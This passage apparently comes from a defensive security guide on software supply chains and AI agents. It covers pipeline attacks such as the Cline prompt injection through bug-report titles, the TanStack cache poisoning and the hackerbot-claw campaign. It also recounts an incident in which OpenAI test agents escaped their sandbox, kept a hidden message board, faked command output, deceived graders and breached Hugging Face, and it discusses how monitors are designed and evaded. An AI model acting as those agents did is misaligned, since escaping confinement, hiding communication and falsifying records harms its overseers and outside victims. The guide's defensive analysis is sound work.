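A hub could limit the reach of a new account's uploads while still letting anyone publish a model and share its link at once. For the first week, the model would stay off the trending list, and likes from other new accounts wouldn't count towards its rank. The hub could also hold back models whose names closely resemble that of a recent release by a well-known company until someone has reviewed them. The fake privacy filter reached the top of the trending list in less than 18 hours, so even a short delay would have taken away most of its visibility.

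Under these limits, an honest newcomer would lose a week of publicity, which would be more annoying for someone whose first model is genuinely popular. A patient attacker could prepare accounts months ahead, but accounts with a history take longer to replace than new ones. The hub could also keep an account's record attached when its owner changes the account's name, as the owner of the ARTEX account did within hours.

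Cost may determine how open smaller hubs can be. Solaiman concedes that not every platform can pay for the monitoring that lets Hugging Face avoid stricter entry rules. For a hub with few staff, short waiting periods and low upload limits cost less than monitoring everyone and harm honest publishers much less than closing registration would.

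## Protecting the build and release pipeline

Limits on new accounts don't stop an attacker who gets control of an established project's release job. That job is allowed to publish, so whatever it uploads reaches users under the project's name, and many of them install updates automatically. In early 2026, a weakness in the pipeline of Cline, an AI coding tool with five million installs, exposed the project's publishing credentials.

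Many open-source projects build and publish with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A file in the repository, called a workflow, lists what each job does, and GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine. Besides the job that publishes releases, a project usually has others that test code or sort bug reports from strangers. Attackers often get into one of those jobs first and use it to reach the release job.

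### How trusted publishing and attestations work

Suppose the developer of the note-taking program publishes it to PyPI from GitHub. With trusted publishing, she doesn't have to store a token that a thief could copy. She first tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish her package. When the release job runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token that names the repository, workflow and branch. The job sends this token to PyPI. If GitHub's signature is valid and the repository and workflow match the ones she registered, PyPI returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, and the job uses it to upload the package.

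The job can use the same identity to get a provenance attestation, a signed statement that ties the package's hash to the repository, the commit and the workflow run. The job calculates the hash, and a signing service issues the statement. A user's software can calculate the hash of the downloaded file, check the signature, and compare the repository and workflow with the expected ones.

| Question about a release | Does a valid attestation answer it? |
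|---|---|
| Is this the same file that the pipeline signed? | Yes |
| Which repository, commit and workflow does it come from? | Yes |
| Did the pipeline run only that commit's code? | No |
| Is the code in that commit honest? | No |
| Did a person approve the release? | Not by itself |

A pipeline almost always runs some code from outside the commit, such as dependencies it installs or files saved by an earlier job. An attacker who controls any of this code can act under the pipeline's identity. If the attacker publishes malware this way, its attestation will still correctly name the pipeline as the publisher.

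### Cline: an agent that sorted bug reports

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent based on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and it could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that it would follow instructions in a report's title. *Clinejection*, his account of the flaw, reports that the agent ran his code every time he tested it on a copy of the repository.

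The agent could read the project's code and write to its bug tracker, but it couldn't change the code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains why these limits weren't enough. The agent's job and the job that published Cline's nightly test version shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later jobs. Someone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache for the nightly job to run, and so steal that job's publishing credentials.

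Those credentials could also publish ordinary releases. Khan points out that the two extension marketplaces Cline used tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. On npm, Cline published its nightly and ordinary releases as the same package.

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page then showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

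On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release stayed up for about eight hours, during which StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The release's only change was an install script that added the OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the harm was small, but somebody could have used the same token to publish a password stealer.

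The intruder probably got in through the sorting agent, though the public evidence doesn't prove it. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job's logs from 31 January to 3 February. He called the agent the most obvious route but wasn't certain. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the intruder found Khan's test before he published it and exploited the same weakness. Rizwan presents the weakness as the cause but doesn't trace the theft.

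### hackerbot-claw: an attacker that called itself an agent

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked the pipelines of at least seven projects, including ones from Microsoft and Datadog. Sharma (2026) describes the campaign in *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity. Most of the attacks exploited a well-known mistake, in which a job that holds the project's credentials also runs code or text from a stranger's pull request.

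Trivy, a popular security scanner, suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole a token from one of its test jobs and 19 minutes later was using it to change the repository. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to the marketplace page of Trivy's editor extension.

Reports differ on how many attacks worked. InfoQ (2026) says the attacker ran code in five of seven repositories, while Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts three as confirmed. Sharma's detailed results also support three. He infers success against Microsoft and Datadog mainly from unexplained pauses in the job logs.

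Nobody has shown that the attacker was autonomous. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, and several companies repeated the claim. Robinson (2026) calls the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, but gives no evidence. Genkin (2026) calls it fully autonomous in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, but also guesses that a security tester was behind it.

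Pillar Security looked more closely at the account's automation files, its public log of results and the session numbers in its pull requests, and judged autonomy highly likely. Cohen writes "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The attacker also tried one project six times in 18 hours and changed the approach after failures, as either an agent or a person with a chatbot would. Whoever ran the account wrote all the files that Pillar examined. The evidence supports a lot of automation, but a person could still have chosen the targets or approved each attack. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* is suitably careful, describing an agent "claiming" to run on Claude.

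An agent's role is clearer on the defending side. One target used Claude to review pull requests, and the attacker rewrote the project's agent instructions to try to make Claude alter files and post a false approval. Claude recognised both attempts and refused. Sharma calls this the only defence that held, but he also reports that the project had restricted Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so it couldn't have changed the code even if it had tried to follow the instructions.

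In Khan's tests, by contrast, Claude obeyed every time. Both the model and the wording of the attack were different, so it's unclear which explains the result. Either way, the restricted commands are the more dependable protection.

AI review is still useful when people can't keep up with the number of pull requests. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that Datadog handles nearly 10,000 a week. Datadog's AI reviewer flagged one of hackerbot-claw's attacks, and the company deployed fixes within nine hours.

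### TanStack: malicious releases with valid attestations

In six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). No AI agent is known to have taken part. The malicious change carried the author name "claude", but TanStack found that the attacker had made up the identity.

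The attack began that morning with a pull request. One of TanStack's jobs automatically ran the proposed code to measure its size, and saved poisoned files to a cache that the release job also used. The attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change, and the release job loaded the files. The malware obtained a publishing credential through trusted publishing and uploaded the packages itself. traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's report, notes that the workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests.

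The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used scale for how well a build process resists tampering. According to The Hacker News, StepSecurity called the attack the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages. The attestations were accurate because TanStack's release workflow had published the files. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that, from npm's perspective, these were legitimate signed releases.

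Accounts differ on whether stricter settings would have helped. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs says TanStack had trusted its whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch. TanStack says the trust was tied to the release workflow on its main branch. If TanStack is right, narrower trust would have made no difference, because the malware was running inside that workflow.

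The malware stole credentials from anyone who installed it and used them to spread. The security company OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI. The malware also planted hooks in Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that it would run again whenever a developer opened either one. Agents were therefore among its targets, but none is known to have helped the attacker.

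The damage varied among companies that installed the packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion stayed within the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

### The npm flaw and the agent-framework releases

Trusted publishing can also fail at the registry. Adebayo reports that Bloom Security found npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. A name can pass to someone else, for example after an owner renames an account, so a stranger who acquired an old name could presumably publish without stealing credentials. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million downloads combined. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

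Bloom also blocked a customer's agent when it tried to install one of these packages. This shows that agents can encounter vulnerable packages, but such packages aren't necessarily malicious, and the agent had nothing to do with the flaw.

On 17 November 2026, two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building agents, appeared on PyPI 33 minutes apart. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the exposure lasted about 45 minutes and that the package is normally downloaded about 190,000 times a month. At that rate, an average 45 minutes would include roughly 200 downloads, some of them for older versions.

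The malware ran every time Python started and searched for cloud and pipeline credentials. The second release also looked for the identity tokens that GitHub jobs use for trusted publishing. If a project installed it in a release job, the attackers could therefore have hijacked that project's package too. The package is for building agents, but the attack worked the same way whether a person or an agent installed it.

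### Keep agents that read public text away from secrets

An agent that reads strangers' bug reports or pull requests should have no publishing credentials and, where possible, no ability to run commands. Rizwan compares giving such an agent a command line to giving one to every GitHub user. Cline has removed its sorting agent and plans to give any replacement read-only access.

The bug-fixing agent is harder to restrict because it has to run tests. Its sandbox (see "Setting an agent's permissions and confining it") should be outside the project's pipeline so that the agent can't reach the pipeline's secrets or cache.

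This step would have blocked the probable route into Cline. It would not have protected TanStack or Trivy, where an ordinary job ran the attacker's code. For those cases, Robinson recommends that jobs for outside pull requests run without secrets or write access, and only after a maintainer approves them. Either measure would probably have protected Trivy's token. TanStack's other test job waited for an approval that never came, but the job that measured code size ran without approval.

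For a small project, the burden is mostly time. Someone has to approve each newcomer's tests, and a volunteer may take days to do it, which can discourage contributors. Sorting reports by hand is also tedious, but a project that gets a few a week hardly needs an agent for it.

### Separate caches and test jobs from the release job

The release job should start on a clean machine and load nothing that another job has saved. The Cline weakness and the TanStack attack both depended on a shared cache, so this step would have stopped either attack chain before it reached the release job. A maintainer with only an hour should start here. Cline has since removed caching from every job that handles publishing credentials. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes of build time, which is negligible for a project with two releases a month.

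Permission settings don't prove that jobs are separate. TanStack's test job was meant to have read-only access, but GitHub saves caches with a different credential, so the setting didn't stop the job from saving them. Maintainers can test the separation by having a test job save a harmless file and checking whether the release job can load it.

Dividing the release into two jobs also helps. One job builds and tests the package but cannot publish it, while the other can publish but only uploads the finished file and never installs dependencies. TanStack's malware ran during the build and test stage, so it would have had no publishing rights to use. The agent-framework malware also could not have reached the identity token it looked for. Malware in the build job could still alter the package before the upload, so that job needs a clean start too.

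Test versions should have their own package name and credential. With this separation, an attacker who broke into Cline's nightly job could have published only to people who had chosen nightly versions. Setting this up takes a few hours, and users of the test version have to switch packages once.

A stranger or an agent could undo all of this by editing a workflow file, so a maintainer should review every change to these files. Workflows should also pin third-party steps to an exact commit. TanStack had not done this, which didn't cause the attack but left attackers another way in.

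### Require a person's approval to publish

The pipeline can build a release automatically and then wait for a maintainer to approve the upload. TanStack criticises trusted publishing for not requiring approval of each release, since any code in the workflow can obtain a publishing credential. If TanStack's upload had been a separate job that needed approval, the malware could not have published a release while the maintainers were merging other changes.

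Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval. But npm accepted the stolen token from any computer, so the intruder never had to go through the pipeline. Projects therefore need to turn off token publishing once trusted publishing works, which would have made Cline's leftover token useless. Endor Labs gave this advice after the attack, according to The Hacker News.

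The approver should see what has changed since the previous release, including the contents of the finished package. Cline's bad release differed from the one before only in its version number and a new install script, so a careful reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the script.

A registry could also require approval, which would cover releases made outside the pipeline. The blog devtake reports that GitHub has outlined "staged publishing" for npm, with a review period before a release.

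A project with one maintainer can't have a second person review its releases this way, but requiring her approval still stops malware from publishing while she is asleep. Approval takes her a few minutes per release and delays urgent fixes when she is away. Adding approvers shortens the delay but gives attackers more accounts to steal. TanStack had seven people with publishing rights on npm and listed that as a weakness. Two or three approvers is reasonable for most small projects.

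### Verify attestations against the expected source

A user who checks only that a package has a valid attestation learns very little, because an attacker can get one for a package built in their own repository. The company's mirror should store the expected repository, workflow and branch for each package and reject releases that don't match. It should also block a release that has no attestation if earlier releases of the same package had them.

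This check works best against someone publishing from a laptop with a stolen token. It might have caught Cline's unauthorised release, but Rizwan describes attestations as new from version 2.4.0, the corrected release. If so, users of earlier versions had no attestation to check. For packages affected by the npm flaw, comparing names would not have been enough, so the mirror should also compare the repository's permanent ID where the attestation includes it.

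Checking the repository, workflow and branch would not have stopped TanStack's malicious releases, because all three were correct. A cooldown would have kept the releases from being installed, since outside researchers reported the malware about half an hour after the first one (see "Checking the packages an agent installs"). TanStack suggests detecting releases that come from an unexpected step of the workflow. This would catch malware that uploads packages itself, but not malware that alters a package before the normal upload.

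A project that already uses trusted publishing can publish attestations with little extra work. Checking them takes more work, because even a small program can have hundreds of dependencies and many publishers provide no attestations. A small team can start with the packages that its release job installs, using a script to record each package's source and warn when it changes.

### Rehearse withdrawing a release

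TanStack learned during the attack that it couldn't withdraw most of the malicious releases. npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on, so the team could only mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't block installation. It then had to ask npm's staff to remove the files, which left them installable for hours longer.

A maintainer can discover such limits with a harmless test package and a second package that depends on it. She publishes a mock bad release, tries to remove it, publishes a corrected version and looks up how to reach the registry's security staff. She should also revoke a publishing token and then try to use it. Cline now tests revoked credentials this way instead of trusting a management page, and doing so in February would have prevented the unauthorised release. Maintainers need to plan separately for the order in which they replace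 credentials after a real attack, because the malware in the TanStack attack could erase a developer's files if the developer revoked a token it had created (see "Responding to an incident").

The rehearsal should include a test message to the project's public security address, preferably from someone the maintainers don't know. Khan's report to Cline went unanswered for 39 days, and a prompt response would have closed the weakness weeks before anyone used the stolen token to publish. The rehearsal takes an afternoon, and once a year is probably enough for a small project.

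## Monitoring agents and spotting an intrusion

A project can withdraw a bad release, or a company stop a straying agent, only after somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on the company's package proxy on 12 May 2026. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, ten weeks later, although its staff or tools had noticed something wrong four times by then. Hugging Face's tools also detected signs of the attack while it was going on.

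### Record the agent, the task, the credential and the person

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent finds a change in one of its 40 repositories that no bug report explains. The code host's log shows which credential made the change. To investigate further, the company has to know which run of the agent held that credential, what task the run had, and who started it. The agent's name alone doesn't identify the run, because at 20 jobs a day the agent completes 7,300 runs a year.

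Every log entry should identify the agent, the run, the task and the credential (by serial number, never the secret itself). It should also record the time, the exact request, the system that received it, and whether that system allowed it. Refused requests are worth keeping because a routine job produces few of them, so an unusual number may be a sign of intrusion. For each run, the company should also store the versions of the model, harness and instructions, any approvals, and the name of the employee responsible for the agent.

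The harness should assign the run's identifier. The agents in the July intrusion chose their own names on the message board, and one of them impersonated another. The shared credential on OpenAI's proxy didn't identify individual agents either. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but found that an agent rebuilt the message board two days later with requests that needed no login, so the proxy had no account name to record.

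Good records can also show two companies that they are investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI learned that its proxy's address and the agents' outside storage account both appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

The company should keep these records for longer than it expects to need them. OpenAI's investigators found that agents first wrote a file to the proxy on 20 April, three months before the discovery. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of that file.

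### Keep the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. Wijk and colleagues saw agents change action logs they could access, even though the agents had realised that this would not affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from another source.

OpenAI likewise found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Yet agents did get false command output into some of the investigators' transcripts. These findings are consistent because a harness can store exactly what the agent's machine sends back, even when that output is false. In one of the agents' tests, a command that should have printed a word and then paused returned immediately with a different word.

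Storing the log elsewhere protects its entries from later changes, but it doesn't make them accurate. The company therefore also needs records from systems that the agent doesn't control. For the bug-fixing agent, the network gateway can record connections and the code host can record changes. Both can send their entries to a store under a separate account, with permission to add entries but not to edit or delete them. If the harness's record differs from the gateway's, the company has reason to investigate.

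The credentials for the monitoring system need the same separation. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud service, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but a single break-in had exposed both the systems and part of the means of monitoring them. To test the separation, the company can take each credential that the agent or its supporting services hold and try to delete a log entry with it.

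Agent logs are also a target for attackers. The attackers who tampered with Cursor's marketplace began by copying old agent sessions that contained credentials. A company that keeps such logs should remove secrets before storing them and let only a few people read the full transcripts.

### Four sources of signal

Network logs record which machine contacted which, and identity logs record each use of a credential. Other systems write these logs, so an agent can't avoid them by misreporting its actions. Two of OpenAI's alerts came from these logs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". This is fairly easy for the bug-fixing agent because each of its tokens should access only one repository, so a request for a second one stands out.

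These logs are less useful when the attacker's traffic looks normal. The July agents sent commands and stolen data through reputable public services, which noze points out would not have triggered an alarm based on a destination's reputation. The agents had also encoded their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

Counting events may help detect an intrusion when their content doesn't reveal it. Hatagale reports 181 enrolments in Hugging Face's private network during the attack in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, but noze interprets the same figure as the number of devices the agents reached. If Hatagale is right, a simple limit on new enrolments would have had a good chance of raising an alarm.

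Host sensors are programs that record activity on a machine, such as which programs start, which files they open and whether one gains administrator rights. They record the commands that actually ran, so they can expose a false answer in a transcript. But an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to switch the sensor off or feed it false data. If an agent runs in a virtual machine, adding a sensor on the host outside it is safer, although that sensor records less detail. A company also has no sensors on other people's machines, and the July agents ran much of their campaign from a container belonging to a Modal customer.

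A monitor gets the sequence of tool calls from the harness. A human or automatic reviewer can block a single call before it runs (see "Setting an agent's permissions and confining it"), while a monitor that reads the whole sequence can connect steps that look harmless separately. For example, the bug-fixing agent might open a settings file, encode some text and contact a new address, steps that each have innocent uses but together suggest theft.

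Hatagale argues that judging one call at a time works against an attacker who has to be careful, but fails against one that can make thousands of mistakes and keep going. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, similarly notes that each probe of Hugging Face fell below the threshold for escalation. A monitor that follows one agent at a time can also miss the full attack. In July, one agent found the user tokens and others used them, so no single run contained the whole attack. The company should also group actions by credential and by target, across all its agents.

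The fourth source is the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Before posting the first message on OpenAI's proxy, an agent considered in its reasoning whether it could communicate by uploading a note. OpenAI also found its agents "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automatic graders. The main weakness of written reasoning is that it can be incomplete or misleading, so an agent may have a harmful plan that doesn't appear there.

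Only whoever runs a model is sure to have access to its full reasoning. Hugging Face could not see its attackers' reasoning during the attack, and a company that rents a model may get only a summary, or nothing. Reading the reasoning can also be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit on roughly 1,300 transcripts and some experiments, or at most about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were extraordinarily long, and reading one from a routine bug fix would cost far less.

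### What OpenAI saw, and what it decided

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision to stop the runs |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open services | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
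| 5 July | After the proxy failed, responders found an unauthorised user account and software that could run commands | OpenAI took the proxy offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of identities linked to the proxy | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May", which is true of one team. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or of its significance.

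The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. Responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym test and saw that its agents were using the proxy both as a message board and as a route into the network, so OpenAI already had most of the information it needed. The company doesn't explain why its staff let the test continue. They may have regarded a port sweep as normal in a hacking exercise, which would be an understandable mistake. Two days later, agents ran their first confirmed commands on the proxy.

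On 5 July, OpenAI did treat the problem as a break-in. CyberScoop stresses that the company took the proxy offline only after the proxy had failed. The repair wiped the message board as a side effect, but nobody dealt with the agents' habit of looking for ways out. The new proxy refused three requests for outside addresses less than 12 hours after it came online. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed these requests at the time.

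OpenAI mentions no alert of its own between 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 19 July. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place in that period. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that finally led to the discovery arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

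Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company largely agrees. Its technical report acknowledges that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

The sensor worked in June, so more sensors would not have fixed the decision to let the test continue. It would have helped to automatically show whoever opened the July incident the earlier alert about the same proxy and the reason for that decision. A company can do this by linking alerts that share a system, a credential or a task. It should also require a name and a written reason whenever somebody closes an alert. It also needs clear rules about who must respond and when to stop a run (see "Responding to an incident").

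### Hugging Face's alert

Hugging Face used a language model to pick out real threats from the constant minor warnings its systems produce. The company credits this system with first revealing the intrusion by connecting several related signals.

The later timeline made the result look less impressive. According to Hatagale and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals correctly but did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody paged the on-call team. noze disagrees in part, writing that the signals were never combined during the attack.

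If Hatagale is right, Hugging Face mainly had to change its rule for when to wake somebody, whereas if noze is right, it also needed better analysis. Hugging Face sped up its alerts to staff, which fits Hatagale's version more closely. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was in July.

People at OpenAI saw the June alert and decided that it didn't require stopping the test. The alert at Hugging Face apparently didn't reach the right people in time. All three of OpenAI's alerts in June and July came at weekends, as did the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company blames the timing, but an organisation should check who would see an alert on a Saturday night.

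A language model suits this kind of sorting because it can read far more alerts than a person and compare entries written in different formats. But some of what it reads comes from the attacker. The SANS Institute describes Hugging Face's records as full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware. An attacker could also plant text in a log to make the model classify an alert as harmless. The model should therefore be able to raise an alert's severity but not lower it below a fixed minimum for serious events, such as when an unknown administrator account appears.

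### OpenAI's claim about its reasoning monitor

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests involved in this incident. The company now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when it made this claim, OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and, for its investigation, had improved the monitor specifically to recognise that behaviour. It doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged, and checking the claim was outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues.

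Even if the claim is correct, the warning might not have come very early. The agents reached the internet early on 8 July and first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so an alert sent just over a day before the breach could have come two days after they got out of the sandbox. It would still have been valuable if the people who received it stopped the test, which the staff who received the June alert did not do.

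### Why most alarms are false

Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the attackers' actions from 11 July, the busiest day, an average of about one every 11 seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 64 hours to read that day's log, even with all the legitimate activity already removed.

Hatagale reports that only 56 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took data out, or about one in 314. A reviewer who read a hundred actions at random would probably see none of the 56. An automatic detector therefore has to select which actions people review, but when harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a very accurate detector flags will be harmless.

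Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. All these figures are invented. The detector would raise about 10 true alarms a day (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours a day, which is more than ten people working full-time could do. The company probably won't hire that many, and its staff will start closing alarms without checking them properly.

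Now suppose every alarm goes to a second check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, this cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of 100.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 9.9 | About 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours |
| After the second check | 8.9 | About 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

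The company loses about one true alarm a day, but one person can check the remaining alarms in a morning. It may well accept this if a harmful agent usually takes several suspicious actions, because it will have other chances to catch the agent. If a single action could be disastrous, such as publishing a release, the company should block it until somebody approves it.

### Why independence is hard to secure

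The second check removes 99% of the false alarms only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Jobs that look like attacks can easily trigger both. For example, if the bug-fixing agent is repairing a login page, it may read code that handles passwords and repeatedly try wrong passwords. Suppose such jobs cause 200 of the 1,000 false alarms, and the second check removes none of them. If it still removes 99% of the other 800, 8 of those remain. The company then has 208 false alarms instead of 10, alongside its 9 true ones.

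Shared blind spots also matter when a company runs two detectors and investigates anything either flags. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same actions.

OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. This is good advice but hard to follow, because two checks can have different names and suppliers and still depend on the same thing. Two monitors that read the same transcript will both treat a false command output in it as true. Two language models may have learned from similar data, and a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either, since they tend to agree when they see that the first check classified an alarm as harmless.

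The best way to reduce the overlap between the two checks is to base them on different evidence. If the first analyzes the model's reasoning, the second could use network and identity logs, without access to the first one's result. The checks should also have separate administrator accounts, so that one stolen credential can't disable both. The company should test the second check on the first one's actual false alarms. Testing it on ordinary actions would overstate its accuracy, because the first check has already filtered out the easy cases.

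Decoys can avoid most of these weaknesses. A decoy is a credential, account or server with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The SANS Institute recommends using them widely because agents can't easily tell them from the real thing, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. On 10 July an agent checked the user tokens it had found on the hub before sharing them. A decoy token in the same dataset would probably have alerted Hugging Face about 19 hours before the agents got anything from its servers, although someone would have had to put it in the right place. Decoys cause some false alarms, for instance when a researcher tests a leaked key before reporting it.

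Hatagale also suggests replaying the recorded July attack against a company's detectors and noting which action first raises an alarm. By noze's daily counts, the 4,000th action happened on 10 July, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers, and the 11,000th late on 11 July, when they were well inside. Hugging Face could not have seen most of the earliest actions because they happened on other companies' machines, so a fair test should include only what the defender's own systems would have recorded. The company should also run a normal day's work through the same detectors, since a detector that flags everything will catch the attack at the first action. A good result shows that the detectors can recognise the July attack, but future attacks may look different.

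## Responding to an incident

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent discovers that one of the agent's tokens has been used to change a repository that no bug report mentions. A thief may have copied the token, an attacker may have deceived the agent with a bug report, or an engineer may have run an experiment without telling anyone. Finding the cause could take hours, and the damage may continue in the meantime. The company therefore has to decide beforehand who can stop the agent and what happens next.

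### Set a time limit for each alert

OpenAI adopted a time limit after the July intrusion. Its reasoning monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue. In June, they let one continue without a published reason (see "Monitoring agents and spotting an intrusion"). The rule might also have helped on 19 July. If the notification and the decision had each taken half an hour, a pause would still have begun more than an hour and a half before the agents read OpenAI's 956 secrets. However, that day's alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only for its reasoning monitors.

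The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody does. The bug-fixing company can use an automatic pause from the start, because at 20 jobs a day an hour's pause delays about one bug fix.

### Stop the agents and every copy

The company should first turn off whatever starts new jobs and then pause every running job. It also has to find anything the jobs created, such as helper agents, extra machines and scheduled tasks. Stopping only the job that caused the alert isn't enough, because the other jobs use the same model and instructions and may have read the same hostile text.

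OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy of the research model. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had missed because it was rarely used.

A company with one agent has far fewer places to search, but engineers may have copied the agent's settings to their laptops or to another team's server. A list of every place where the agent runs makes the shutdown much faster. The company can test its off switch by starting a harmless job in each place and checking that the switch stops every job.

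Pausing a virtual machine is better than deleting it, because its memory may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. If the agents belong to somebody else, as they did in the Hugging Face incident in July, the victim can't stop them and has to start by cutting off their access.

### Cut outbound access

The company should block the agent's traffic at the network gateway, because an agent that controls its own machine can undo a block set on that machine. The block also has to cover supporting services, such as the package mirror. On 20 July OpenAI denied all outbound access to its research workloads, deleted private links to its web cache and blocked the package proxy, which it later removed. It also had to prevent anyone from creating new public entry points, because agents had opened some the day before.

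Responders sometimes watch an intruder to learn how far it has got, but this is riskier when the intruder is an agent. At the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face, an agent could have taken more than 300 actions during an hour of watching. Closing one route at a time also works badly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes attackers that rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Disconnecting the whole affected part of the network at once is usually better, despite the interruption.

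### Preserve evidence, then clear shared storage

Before anyone repairs a machine, the company should copy its disk and memory, the gateway logs, the harness's transcripts and any storage the agents shared, because evidence can disappear quickly. OpenAI's chronology records that the containers and disks agents had created on 19 July were deleted at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

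The files that OpenAI's responders had saved from the agents' account at Organization 1 also contained Hugging Face credentials. Finding these credentials led to the call that connected the two investigations. If the responders had deleted the account's contents without saving them, the link might have taken longer to find.

Leaving the originals in place is also dangerous because later agents can use them, as they did on 19 July with the stolen signing key in the package proxy's cache. Those agents could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not need to leave a hidden program on the server, and a malware scan would have found nothing.

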